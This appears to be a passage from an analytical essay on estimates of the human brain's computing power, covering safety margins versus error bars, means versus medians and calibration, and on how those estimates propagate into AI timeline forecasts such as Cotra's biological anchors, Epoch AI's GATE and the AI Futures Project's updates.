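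For example, suppose she gives 60% weight to the synaptic count, with its range of 2.4 orders of magnitude around 1e15 FLOP/s. She gives 20% to models of whole groups of neurons, centred on 1e12, and 20% to models that include detailed dendrites or update every synapse every millisecond, centred on 1e18. Both alternatives have the same spread as the synaptic count. Her median stays at 1e15, but her 90% range now runs from about 3e11 to 3e18. That is seven orders of magnitude, nearly three times as wide as before. She would give only about a 63% chance that the answer lies within Carlsmith's range.

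The weights in this example are invented, but a real forecast shows how much a range can depend on one choice of data or model. Sandberg's emulation forecast extrapolated how much computing power a dollar would buy in 2100. With one set of historical prices, the median was 7.7e20 million instructions per second, and the 90% range spanned 37 orders of magnitude. With another set, the median was 6.4e8 million operations per second, and the top of the 90% range was 4.9e18. The first median is more than a hundred times higher than the top of the second range. Each range included the uncertainty within its own data set, but not the possibility that the other data set was the better guide.

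Estimates of the brain's computing power can depend just as heavily on the choice of comparison. Paul Christiano compared the brain with the V100 graphics chip by how fast each moves data. He estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes per second over short distances and 1e9 over long ones, compared with 1e12 and 3e11 for the chip. If two machines are about equally good in one respect and we know nothing else about them, the best guess is that they are about equally good in others. Carlsmith gives the example of two bakers whose cheesecake crusts are equally good, and whose fillings are therefore probably equally good too. Since the V100 performs 1e14 FLOP/s and moves data faster than the brain, the comparison suggests at most 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain.

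A comparison by memory gives a much higher figure. At one byte per synapse, just storing the brain's synaptic weights would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Those chips would perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s, at least 3,000 times the figure from the first comparison. Carlsmith hasn't checked Christiano's figures and gives the argument little weight. But both comparisons use the same brain and chip, so the difference comes entirely from which property the modeller compares.

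### Cushions and error bars

A safety margin raises an estimate, whereas an error bar leaves the central estimate unchanged and shows how far the true value might lie on either side. The two are easy to confuse because both are often given as "a factor of ten".

Suppose a modeller starts with a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s and worries that it neglects five processes: dendrites, ion channels, learning chemistry, glia and neuromodulators. To be safe, she multiplies by ten for each. Together, the five margins raise the estimate by a factor of 1e5, to 1e20 FLOP/s.

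The modeller's figure of 1e20 FLOP/s is an upper bound. Suppose each of the five processes does multiply the computation by something between 1 and 10, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The median multiplier is then about 3 for each process and about 300 for all five together, which gives 3e17 FLOP/s. The total has only a 1 in 120 chance of exceeding 1e19, and it reaches 1e20 only if all five processes are at their maximum. Anyone who uses 1e20 as a best guess will be about 300 times too high, even if the modeller's worries about the five processes are justified.

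Upper bounds are useful when only one kind of mistake matters. A laboratory buying a computer to run a simulation can reasonably add a safety margin, since a machine that is too small is useless. But a safety margin doesn't make an estimate cautious for every purpose. For someone who wants to know whether existing computers could already match the brain, overestimating the computing power needed is the more serious mistake.

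Carlsmith's hundredfold allowance is partly an error bar and partly a safety margin. With exactly one FLOP per synaptic event, his range would be 1e13 to 1e15, with its midpoint at 1e14. He applies the allowance only to the top of the range, raising the top to 1e17. This widens the range, as an error bar does, but it also moves the midpoint to 1e15, which adds a tenfold safety margin. A symmetrical error bar would also allow for events that need only a hundredth of a FLOP, perhaps because a program can summarise many synapses at once. The range would then be 1e11 to 1e17, with its midpoint back at 1e14.

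Carlsmith considers it plausible that fewer than 1e13 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain, but argues for this separately and doesn't include it in the range.

### Why the average misleads

With ranges this wide, the mean can be far from any typical value. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 1e13, 1e15 or 1e17 FLOP/s. The median is 1e15, but the mean is about 3.4e16, because the highest value contributes almost all of the total.

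Forecasters often use a log-normal distribution for quantities like this, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If its standard deviation is one order of magnitude, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies within a factor of ten of the median. The ratio of the mean to the median depends only on this spread:

mean ÷ median = exp((s × ln 10)² ÷ 2)

Here s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, ln 10 is about 2.3, and exp is the exponential function. For a median of 1e15 FLOP/s, the formula gives:

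| Standard deviation | Mean ÷ median | Mean | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order | 14 | 1.4e16 | about 87% |
| 2 orders | 40,000 | 4e19 | about 99% |

The mean therefore rises as a forecaster becomes less certain, even if she has no new reason to think the brain needs more computing power. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, she would report a mean of 4e19 while thinking the true figure is 99% likely to be lower.

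A mean above the median isn't evidence for a high figure, as we can see by reversing the question. Suppose a data centre performs 1e18 FLOP/s, and we want to know how many brains it could match. At the median estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, it could match 1,000. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, dividing by the mean FLOP/s per brain gives only about 70 brains, but the mean number of brains, calculated from the same distribution, is about 14,000. The first average makes brains look hard to match and the second makes them look easy, while the median gives 1,000 in both calculations.

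A mean is still the right choice for some purposes, such as working out the expected electricity bill for a computer that must match the brain, however much computing power that takes. For a best guess, the median and a few percentiles are more informative.

### What Carlsmith's probabilities mean

Carlsmith gave only two probabilities for matching the brain's performance on tasks: a better than even chance that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. He describes these as credences, meaning his own degrees of confidence, not statistics from repeated trials.

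The first statement puts his median at 1e15 or below. The second limits the upper tail of his distribution but doesn't determine its width. A log-normal distribution with its median at 1e15 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude would give only about a 1 in 740 chance that more than 1e21 is needed. Raising that chance to almost 10% would take a standard deviation of nearly five orders of magnitude. Both distributions fit his statements, but the wider one would put too much probability on requirements above 7e21, which the energy limit makes very unlikely.

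He was more specific about what different amounts of computing power would pay for:

| FLOP/s | What it would pay for | Carlsmith's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | Models that don't represent every neuron and synapse | Plausibly enough, even for a fairly brain-like model |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | About one FLOP per synaptic event, with simple neuron models | Plausible, and the usual assumption in earlier estimates |
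| 1e15 to 1e17 | About 100 FLOPs per event, with neuron models up to Hodgkin-Huxley | A fairly brain-like model might need this, especially for learning |
| Above 1e17 | Detailed biophysics, large networks for each neuron or demanding learning rules | Possible, but with little strong evidence in favour |

He doesn't give finer probabilities for task matching because they would depend on how efficient the best possible algorithms are, and the brain provides little evidence about that. He compares this to asking how many FLOP/s superintelligent aliens would use to do the brain's tasks.

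The finer probabilities in his appendix are for the narrower question of how many FLOP/s it would take to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. He chose this model because it best fits the evidence he had studied most closely. His median for it is about 1e15 FLOP/s. Task matching allows any method, including ones that need far less computation than this model, so its median could be well below 1e15.

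### Why so much uncertainty is reasonable

The main reason for a wide range is that neuroscientists have no agreed theory of what most of the brain's circuits compute. Without one, they can't say how good a model has to be. Carlsmith compares this to predicting a conversation. A program might predict the common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. A neuron model that predicts most spikes might be missing something equally important, or the spikes it gets wrong might not matter. Also, laboratory animals usually do simple tasks, such as choosing between two options, so a model that works for those tasks may fail on harder ones.

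This ignorance widens the range in both directions, because researchers can't tell which details a program needs or which it could leave out.

Experts also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Stephen Larson thinks we should assume the highest computing requirements by default until we know what simplifications are possible. Markus Meister accepts that protein circuits could in theory do complex chemical computing, but Carlsmith counts him among those who assume a simple model by default.

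Evolution can be used to support either default assumption about the brain's complexity. Erik De Schutter pointed out that evolution works by adding complexity, which suggests that brains are complicated at every level. A physicist and a neuroscientist argued the opposite. The earliest neurons probably did something very simple, such as responding to a stimulus, and evolution tends to recombine simple parts rather than build complex computation into each one. Neurons in the human brain also don't look very different from those in very simple animals.

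Many of the experts admitted that researchers' opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition they trained in, or wanting their own research to be important and feasible. So more interviews like these are unlikely to settle it.

Carlsmith separates the question of how neuroscientists should do research from the question of how someone should bet now on what that research will find. These defaults tend to mix up the two. De Schutter's advice to study the underlying mechanisms first and simplify later is a reasonable answer to the first question. But a forecaster can't wait for the results, and a detail can deserve study without being likely to matter. She can give each default some weight, which produces a wide distribution. A narrow distribution would require her to be confident that one side is right.

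Neuroscientists have also been wrong about basic facts for decades. They believed that the brain had ten glia for every neuron, though studies of brain tissue had supported a ratio of about one to one all along, according to a 2016 review that Carlsmith cites. A widely accepted number can therefore be ten times too high even when the data to correct it already exist.

Other basic numbers are still uncertain. A 1995 estimate puts the number of neurons in the primary visual cortex at about 3e8. Carlsmith suspects that this is too low, possibly by a factor of ten, because two recent counts of the same region in chimpanzees found about 7e8 and 1.4e9, which themselves differ by a factor of two. Synapses are even harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

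### How often people's ranges are too narrow

Psychologists have tested how well people judge their own uncertainty by asking them to give ranges for checkable quantities. In a study published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, for quantities such as annual egg production in the United States. About 2% of the right answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but about 43% did.

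Experts also underestimate uncertainty in their own fields. In 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven well-known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment on a clay foundation could get before it failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1986 that physicists had often underestimated the uncertainty in their measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

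If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that miss as often as those in Alpert and Raiffa's study are only about a third as wide as they should be. The same correction would widen the three-factor calculation's range from 2.4 orders of magnitude to about seven. This is only a rough guide, because guessing egg production is very different from estimating the brain's computing power. But the physicists and engineers had good theories and direct measurements, which brain estimates lack, so there is little reason to expect error ranges for the brain to be more reliable.

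These studies also used questions with known answers. Nobody can yet check an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, so the people who make these estimates get none of the feedback that might teach them to give wider ranges.

### When width is a symptom of something else

A range can also be wide because people are answering different questions. AI Impacts' survey, for example, mixes estimates for matching the brain's performance on tasks with estimates for emulating the brain. Defining the question more clearly would reduce that kind of width, but better measurements of the brain wouldn't.

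Choosing a clearer question is difficult. For example, someone could ask how many FLOP/s a "brain-like" system needs. Carlsmith imagines a system that divides its work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, but runs each hemisphere in the most efficient way possible, using nothing that resembles neurons. If this system counts as brain-like, the answer again depends on how efficient algorithms can be. If it doesn't, someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough, and any choice will be somewhat arbitrary.

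Task matching avoids that problem but leaves some choices open. Carlsmith means the tasks of a typical brain, not of an imaginary one that combines Einstein's physics with the best human performance at everything else. Brain size varies by up to a factor of two among normal adults, which is too little to matter in an estimate that spans four orders of magnitude. Most of the width that remains after these choices is real uncertainty about how much computation the tasks take. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects instead that even the right figure would be of little help in predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

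Another problem is that the experts Carlsmith interviewed may not represent their field. He found them partly through recommendations from other interviewees and through personal and professional connections, and they had to be willing to discuss the question. A neuroscientist who thinks a FLOP/s figure for the brain is meaningless might well decline. If the interviewees lean towards lower figures, as Carlsmith suspects, a forecaster should raise the estimate somewhat. She should probably widen the range too, because people who recommend one another are likely to agree more than their field does as a whole.

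Forecasters can also easily make a range too wide by including everything that nobody can rule out. Neuroscientists know so little about learning that they can't rule out very large computing requirements for it. Carlsmith argues that "we can't rule out X" doesn't mean X should be the best guess. Nobody can rule out very small requirements either. A forecaster's probabilities have to add up to 100%, so she needs a reason to shift probability to 1e21 FLOP/s from other figures. The large network that imitates a rat neuron is such a reason, though Carlsmith considers it weak, and a general sense that biology is complicated is a much weaker one.

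### Must one of the routes to a higher figure be right?

Carlsmith lists eight ways in which his range could be too low, including finer time steps, complex dendrites, demanding learning rules and mistakes in the basic numbers. Each may be unlikely, but with so many, it seems at least one should be right. If each had an independent 10% chance of being right, there would be a 57% chance that at least one was, so his range would probably be too low.

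His first reply is that the routes, such as complex synapses and complex dendrites, aren't independent. He also has the impression that experts tend to favour either simplicity or complexity in general, so if those who favour simplicity are wrong about one mechanism, they may be wrong about several. In the extreme case, where all eight routes are right or wrong together, the chance that any of them is right falls from 57% to 10%.

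Correlation between the routes makes a higher figure less likely, which supports Carlsmith's central estimate. But it also makes a very high figure more likely, which gives the distribution a longer upper tail. If eight routes each have a 10% chance of being right and are independent, there is only about a 4% chance that three or more are right. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 10% chance that all eight are.

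His second reply is stronger. Several of the routes to a higher figure have counterparts that lead to a lower one. The estimates of synapse count and firing rate could be too high or too low, and the brain's tasks might need coarser or finer time steps. Some reasons for a lower figure would apply even if one of the routes to a higher one were correct. For example, even if each neuron does need as much computation as a small network, redundancy among neurons might let a program avoid simulating them one by one.

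## What the extra orders of magnitude do to AI forecasts

When a forecaster multiplies her brain estimate by ten or a hundred, she also pushes back the date at which computers will reach it. The delay can be much smaller than the factor suggests, because the available computing power grows by multiplication too:

delay in years = log(factor) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold safety margin adds 3.3 years to a forecast and a hundredfold margin adds 6.6. If computing power grows only 10% a year, the same margins add 24 and 48 years.

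### How many years a cushion adds

The growth rate depends on what the forecaster is waiting for. Someone with a fixed budget has to wait for improvements in hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, assumes price-performance currently improves by 27.5% a year.

The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown much faster, because developers also spend more and train for longer. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* fits a line through twelve leading models from 2012 to 2026 and finds growth of about 3.5 times a year, and it cites an earlier estimate of 4.2 times.

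Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never been given the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching the same capability takes about a sixth as much computation as the year before.

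| What grows | Growth per year | Delay from a tenfold cushion | Delay from a hundredfold cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.275 times | 9.5 years | 19 years |
| Frontier training compute | 3.5 times | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Training compute and algorithms together | 21 times | 9 months | 18 months |

The last row is the product of the two rates above it. It gives the growth rate of what forecasters call effective compute, the amount of computation older algorithms would need to get the same result. This rate already includes the effect of cheaper hardware, which contributes to the growth in training compute.

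A hundredfold safety margin can therefore delay the forecast date by 19 years or by 18 months, depending on how fast the available computing power grows. Moravec and Kurzweil charted affordable computing power, which grows slowly, so their dates were much more sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power than a forecast based on effective compute would be today.

### If growth slows

Training compute can't keep growing this fast forever. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that building a model a hundred times larger every two years would require companies to expand computing capacity tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing it every three years would still require nearly fivefold growth a year. OpenAI used less compute in pretraining, the first stage of training, for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because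 it also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments.

An Epoch AI analysis attributes about 40% of the growth in frontier training compute to the use of more chips. If developers stopped adding chips and everything else continued, training compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, and a tenfold safety margin would add three years to a forecast instead of 1.8. If algorithmic progress also slowed, to twofold a year, effective compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year, and the same margin would add 19 months instead of nine.

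A slowdown also means that the last part of a cushion adds the most delay. Suppose effective compute grows 21-fold a year until the end of 2029, then only as fast as hardware price-performance. If a system would be feasible at the end of 2028, adding a hundredfold cushion moves the forecast back by about seven and a half years. The first year covers a factor of 21, and the remaining factor of about five takes another six and a half years. The same cushion would have added only 18 months if compute had kept growing 21-fold a year.

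The growth rates themselves are uncertain because AI companies rarely publish their training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses for training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. On *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had guessed 3e26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models but now thought several were probably below 1e26. He added that Anthropic's largest models might still exceed that figure.

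An error of this size has a modest effect on the conversion from compute to years. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP in 2020. If the frontier had reached 3e26 by 2026, training compute would have grown 3.2 times a year, and a tenfold cushion would add two years. If it had reached only 1e26, training compute would have grown 2.6 times a year, and the cushion would add 2.4 years. But the models' capabilities are the same in both cases, so if they took less computation, algorithms must have improved more. McCandlish likewise credits many recent gains to algorithms. The error mostly changes how much of the growth in effective compute is attributed to training compute and how much to algorithms.

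### How Cotra turned a brain into a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, shows how an estimate of the brain's computing power feeds into a full AI forecast. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, then projected when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

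For the part of her forecast that relied most on the brain, she proceeded roughly as follows:

1. She took 1e15 FLOP/s as her median for the brain and spread her probability over many orders of magnitude on either side.
2. She raised the median to 1e16 for an AI model, ten times the brain figure.
3. She converted the model's FLOP/s into a number of parameters, with a median of about 3e14.
4. She estimated the training data from the number of parameters. Experiments with smaller networks suggested that the data needed grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.
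5. She multiplied the data by the computation needed to process each example. Examples could be short or long, depending on how long the model has to act before it learns how well it did.

Cotra assumed her model would need ten times the brain's computing power because she expected engineers' first successful designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. She compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, and AI systems with animals such as bees. These comparisons are loose, and the tenfold increase was her judgement, separate from the allowances in Carlsmith's estimate.

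In her method, any safety margin added to the brain estimate produces a larger margin in the training estimate. A model ten times the size needs ten times as much computation per example and 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many examples, so training it takes 63 times as much computation, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more. A hundredfold safety margin raises the training requirement about 4,000-fold.

In 2020 Cotra expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years and spending on the largest training runs to double every two years. If the computation needed for a given result also halved every three years, near the slower end of what she assumed, effective compute would grow about 2.35-fold a year. Her tenfold increase alone delayed the forecast by nearly five years at that rate, and would add 16 months at today's rate of 21-fold a year.

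She gave about 65% of her weight to estimates of this kind. Her other approaches used the brain figure differently. One counted only the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 1e15 FLOP/s, 30 years of life come to about 1e24 FLOP, and adding a tenfold safety margin to the brain figure raises that total exactly tenfold. Another counted the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she put at about 1e41 FLOP. The size of a modern human brain has little effect on that total.

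The wide brain estimate was therefore only one reason her final distribution was wide. Uncertainty about how long the training examples have to be, and about whether a system has to repeat some of evolution's work, also mattered a great deal. *GATE* summarises her estimates as a range of 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP. Computing power would take about 22 years to cross those eight orders of magnitude if it grew 2.35-fold a year, but only six years if it grew 21-fold a year. She expected spending to rise more slowly once it reached about 1% of a large economy's output, which would stretch the 22 years to as much as 36. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, with a lot of probability decades earlier and later.

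In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that training on short tasks might produce it. The change was not based on new evidence about neurons. It was about ten years, twice the delay from her tenfold increase in model size. In a 2023 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do almost all remote jobs.

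Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing the result of one extrapolation, and she also called for much more and better evidence.

### Does GATE count the same uncertainty twice?

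Epoch AI's *GATE* simulates how investment in AI, automation and economic growth affect one another. It needs a figure for the computing power an AI system uses while doing the hardest human tasks. *GATE* starts with Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, which is about 3e22 FLOP per year, and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, to 1e24 FLOP per year, because the brain "is known to be highly efficient". It then allows two orders of magnitude on either side. In FLOP/s, the central figure is about 3e16 and the range is 3e14 to 3e18.

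Whether the increase makes sense depends on what "efficient" means. If it means that the brain uses little energy, the adjustment is a mistake. A brain that runs on 20 watts and a computer that runs on 20,000 watts can do the same number of operations per second, so the difference in wattage should be counted as an electricity cost.

The increase is easier to defend if it means that the brain gets more out of each operation than present software does, because Carlsmith's figure assumes software that engineers may not have yet. *GATE* also has a separate variable for improvements in algorithms, so its simulated software can catch up with the brain over time. But Carlsmith's hundredfold allowance at the top of his range had already raised its midpoint tenfold, so some of the increase probably covers the same worry again. Current AI models also take little computing power to run, which makes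 it doubtful that present software needs 30 times the brain's FLOP/s.

The safety margin also shifts the error bar upward. Epoch AI centres the bar on the raised figure, so the low end of 3e14 leaves out the bottom one and a half orders of magnitude of Carlsmith's range, and the high end is 30 times Carlsmith's.

At *GATE*'s initial rate of hardware improvement, the increase from 1e15 to 3e16 would delay affordable automation of the hardest tasks by about 14 years. Including its initial software improvement of 70% a year shortens the delay to about four and a half years. The simulation won't produce exactly these delays, because its growth rates respond to investment and slow as technology approaches its limits.

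*GATE* also needs a figure for training, and takes 1e36.5 FLOP from Cotra as a rough central estimate. Cotra's figure is based on Carlsmith's brain estimate and her tenfold increase to it. An error in the brain estimate would therefore affect both the running and training figures, which a user who varies them separately could miss.

The training figure in *GATE* may include a further safety margin. Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms, while *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, and its explanation of the figure doesn't mention correcting for the five years of progress in between. At the rate *GATE* cites elsewhere, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, that correction would lower the requirement by a factor of 100.

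### Counting minds instead of years

Two recent papers use an estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain to convert computing capacity into a number of minds. A tenfold safety margin in that estimate makes the number of minds ten times smaller, whatever the growth rate.

| Forecast or estimate | Central figure, FLOP/s | Range, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's AI model (2020) | 1e16 | Many orders of magnitude |
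| *GATE*, hardest tasks | 3e16 | 3e14 to 3e18 |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 1e15 | Uses Carlsmith's central figure |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 1e16 | 1e15 to 1e17 |

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence. It uses 1e15 without adding a safety margin. One of its two methods estimates how many of these systems the world's AI chips could run, and the other estimates demand for them. Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s, and that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit.

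That conclusion makes the brain estimate less important. If chips could run a hundred times as many digital minds as anyone wants, adding a tenfold safety margin to the estimate would reduce capacity to ten times demand without changing the number of minds in use. The margin would affect that number only if it brought capacity below demand.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, by Sachin Sharma, does not estimate demand, so the brain figure affects its counts directly. Sharma estimates that the world's AI hardware could perform between 1.8e21 and 1.1e22 FLOP/s in 2024. At 1e16 FLOP/s per brain, that is 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents, and at 1e15 it is ten times as many. Even the higher count conflicts with the paper's later claim that tens of millions of brain-equivalents in 2025 is a robust conclusion.

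Sharma's range is also narrower than the disagreement it is meant to represent. It leaves out everything below 1e15, where Carlsmith put half of his range, and later in the paper Sharma puts the top of the published estimates at 1e18. Sharma starts with spikes crossing synapses and mentions dendrites, glia and neuromodulators as reasons for going higher, but gives no reasons for going lower. This does little harm to a rough yardstick, but it matters more to someone planning for a population of digital minds, because a figure that is too high for one brain makes the possible population look too small.

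### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. He pointed out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as a brain does. Brains and computers use energy so differently that matching the brain's wattage means nothing. He thought matching its operations per second was equally meaningless.

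He argued mainly that the computation needed for AGI depends on the algorithms, and falls as builders understand the problem better. Engineers won't copy the brain's design, he argued, and their own may need far more computation than the brain at first and far less later. He doubted that anyone would ever build AGI by training a network of 3e14 parameters with the methods of 2020. He also cited Moravec's brain-based forecast of 1988, which put human-level AI at about 2010.

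On this view, a better brain estimate wouldn't improve the forecast. Narrowing the uncertainty from four orders of magnitude to one would make the forecast look more precise, but the brain's computing power still wouldn't determine when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he read Cotra's report as setting loose bounds. He thought that if developers could afford to train a brain-sized model on enormous amounts of data, or even to repeat something like evolution, it would be surprising if none of them had found a way to build transformative AI. On that reading, her median is closer to a soft upper limit on the date than to a best guess, so a safety margin in the brain estimate is acceptable.

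Kokotajlo had already suggested a version that depends less on brains. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asked what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power. He thought they could probably build transformative AI. A forecaster who agrees can spread her probability over those twelve orders of magnitude and estimate how fast effective compute will cross them. She doesn't need an estimate of the brain's computing power, though one may influence how she spreads the probability.

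Events since then support Yudkowsky on the brain figure. The largest error in Cotra's forecast was probably about algorithmic progress. If the computation needed for a given result had halved every three years, six years of progress would have reduced it fourfold. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the older rate that *GATE* cites, the reduction is about 250-fold. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it is about 47,000-fold, if that rate held throughout. These reductions are about 60 and 12,000 times as large as the fourfold one. Even a factor of 60 matches the effect of a tenfold error in the brain figure, after her method has enlarged that error.

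A single measure of computation has also become a poorer guide to what a system can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training (lower is better). According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on a general index of capability (149 against 137). Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, had improved o3, but pretraining loss doesn't reflect that improvement.

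But AI has still improved as computing power has grown. Training compute has increased about a thousandfold since GPT-3, while developers have steadily improved the same broad family of methods. Cotra's model assumed a similar pattern, but with slower growth. Her use of effective compute has held up better than her use of the brain to estimate how much is needed.

A frontier training run of 3e26 FLOP in 2026 is roughly equivalent to between 8e28 and 1.4e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress. Her estimate for brain-sized models trained on short tasks was about 1e32. *GATE*'s central figure is five to eight orders of magnitude above the frontier. If transformative AI arrives in the next year or two, it will have needed an amount of compute near the low end of her distribution. Even this would not refute her distribution, because it is so wide, but that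 width also meant it gave little warning of which decade to prepare for. Karnofsky's soft upper limit would hold by a wide margin, but anyone who had planned around the median would have started far too late.

### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, still estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, basing the estimate on what AI systems can already do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the new model assumed AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

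The group's main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

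That threshold is a judgement, much like the number of FLOPs per synaptic event, and the same formula converts a difference in it into a delay. A threefold difference is about 1.6 doublings, which adds a little over six months at Kokotajlo's rate. The delay is shorter if each doubling takes less time than the last, as some forecasters expect.

The group knew the threshold was weak. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up those companies' own programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5. The group estimates how quickly that extra speed doubles, then extends the trend until it reaches the level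 of an automated coder.

In November 2026 a METR report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Thezvi thinks arrival in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

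Faster progress makes a safety margin on the brain estimate matter even less. If effective compute now grows by orders of magnitude twice as fast as before, a tenfold margin adds four and a half months to the forecast instead of nine. Across the range METR considers plausible, it adds three to seven months.

There is independent evidence of acceleration over a longer period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, with the change in about April 2024. METR's newer result is harder to check because it concerns a single company, and Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying it could help competitors.

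Like brain estimates, the new methods rely on a measurable quantity that may not capture what matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI manages far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends suggest. If real work simply required a benchmark horizon ten times longer, AI would reach it about 13 months later at Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time. But Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and no fixed margin can account for it.
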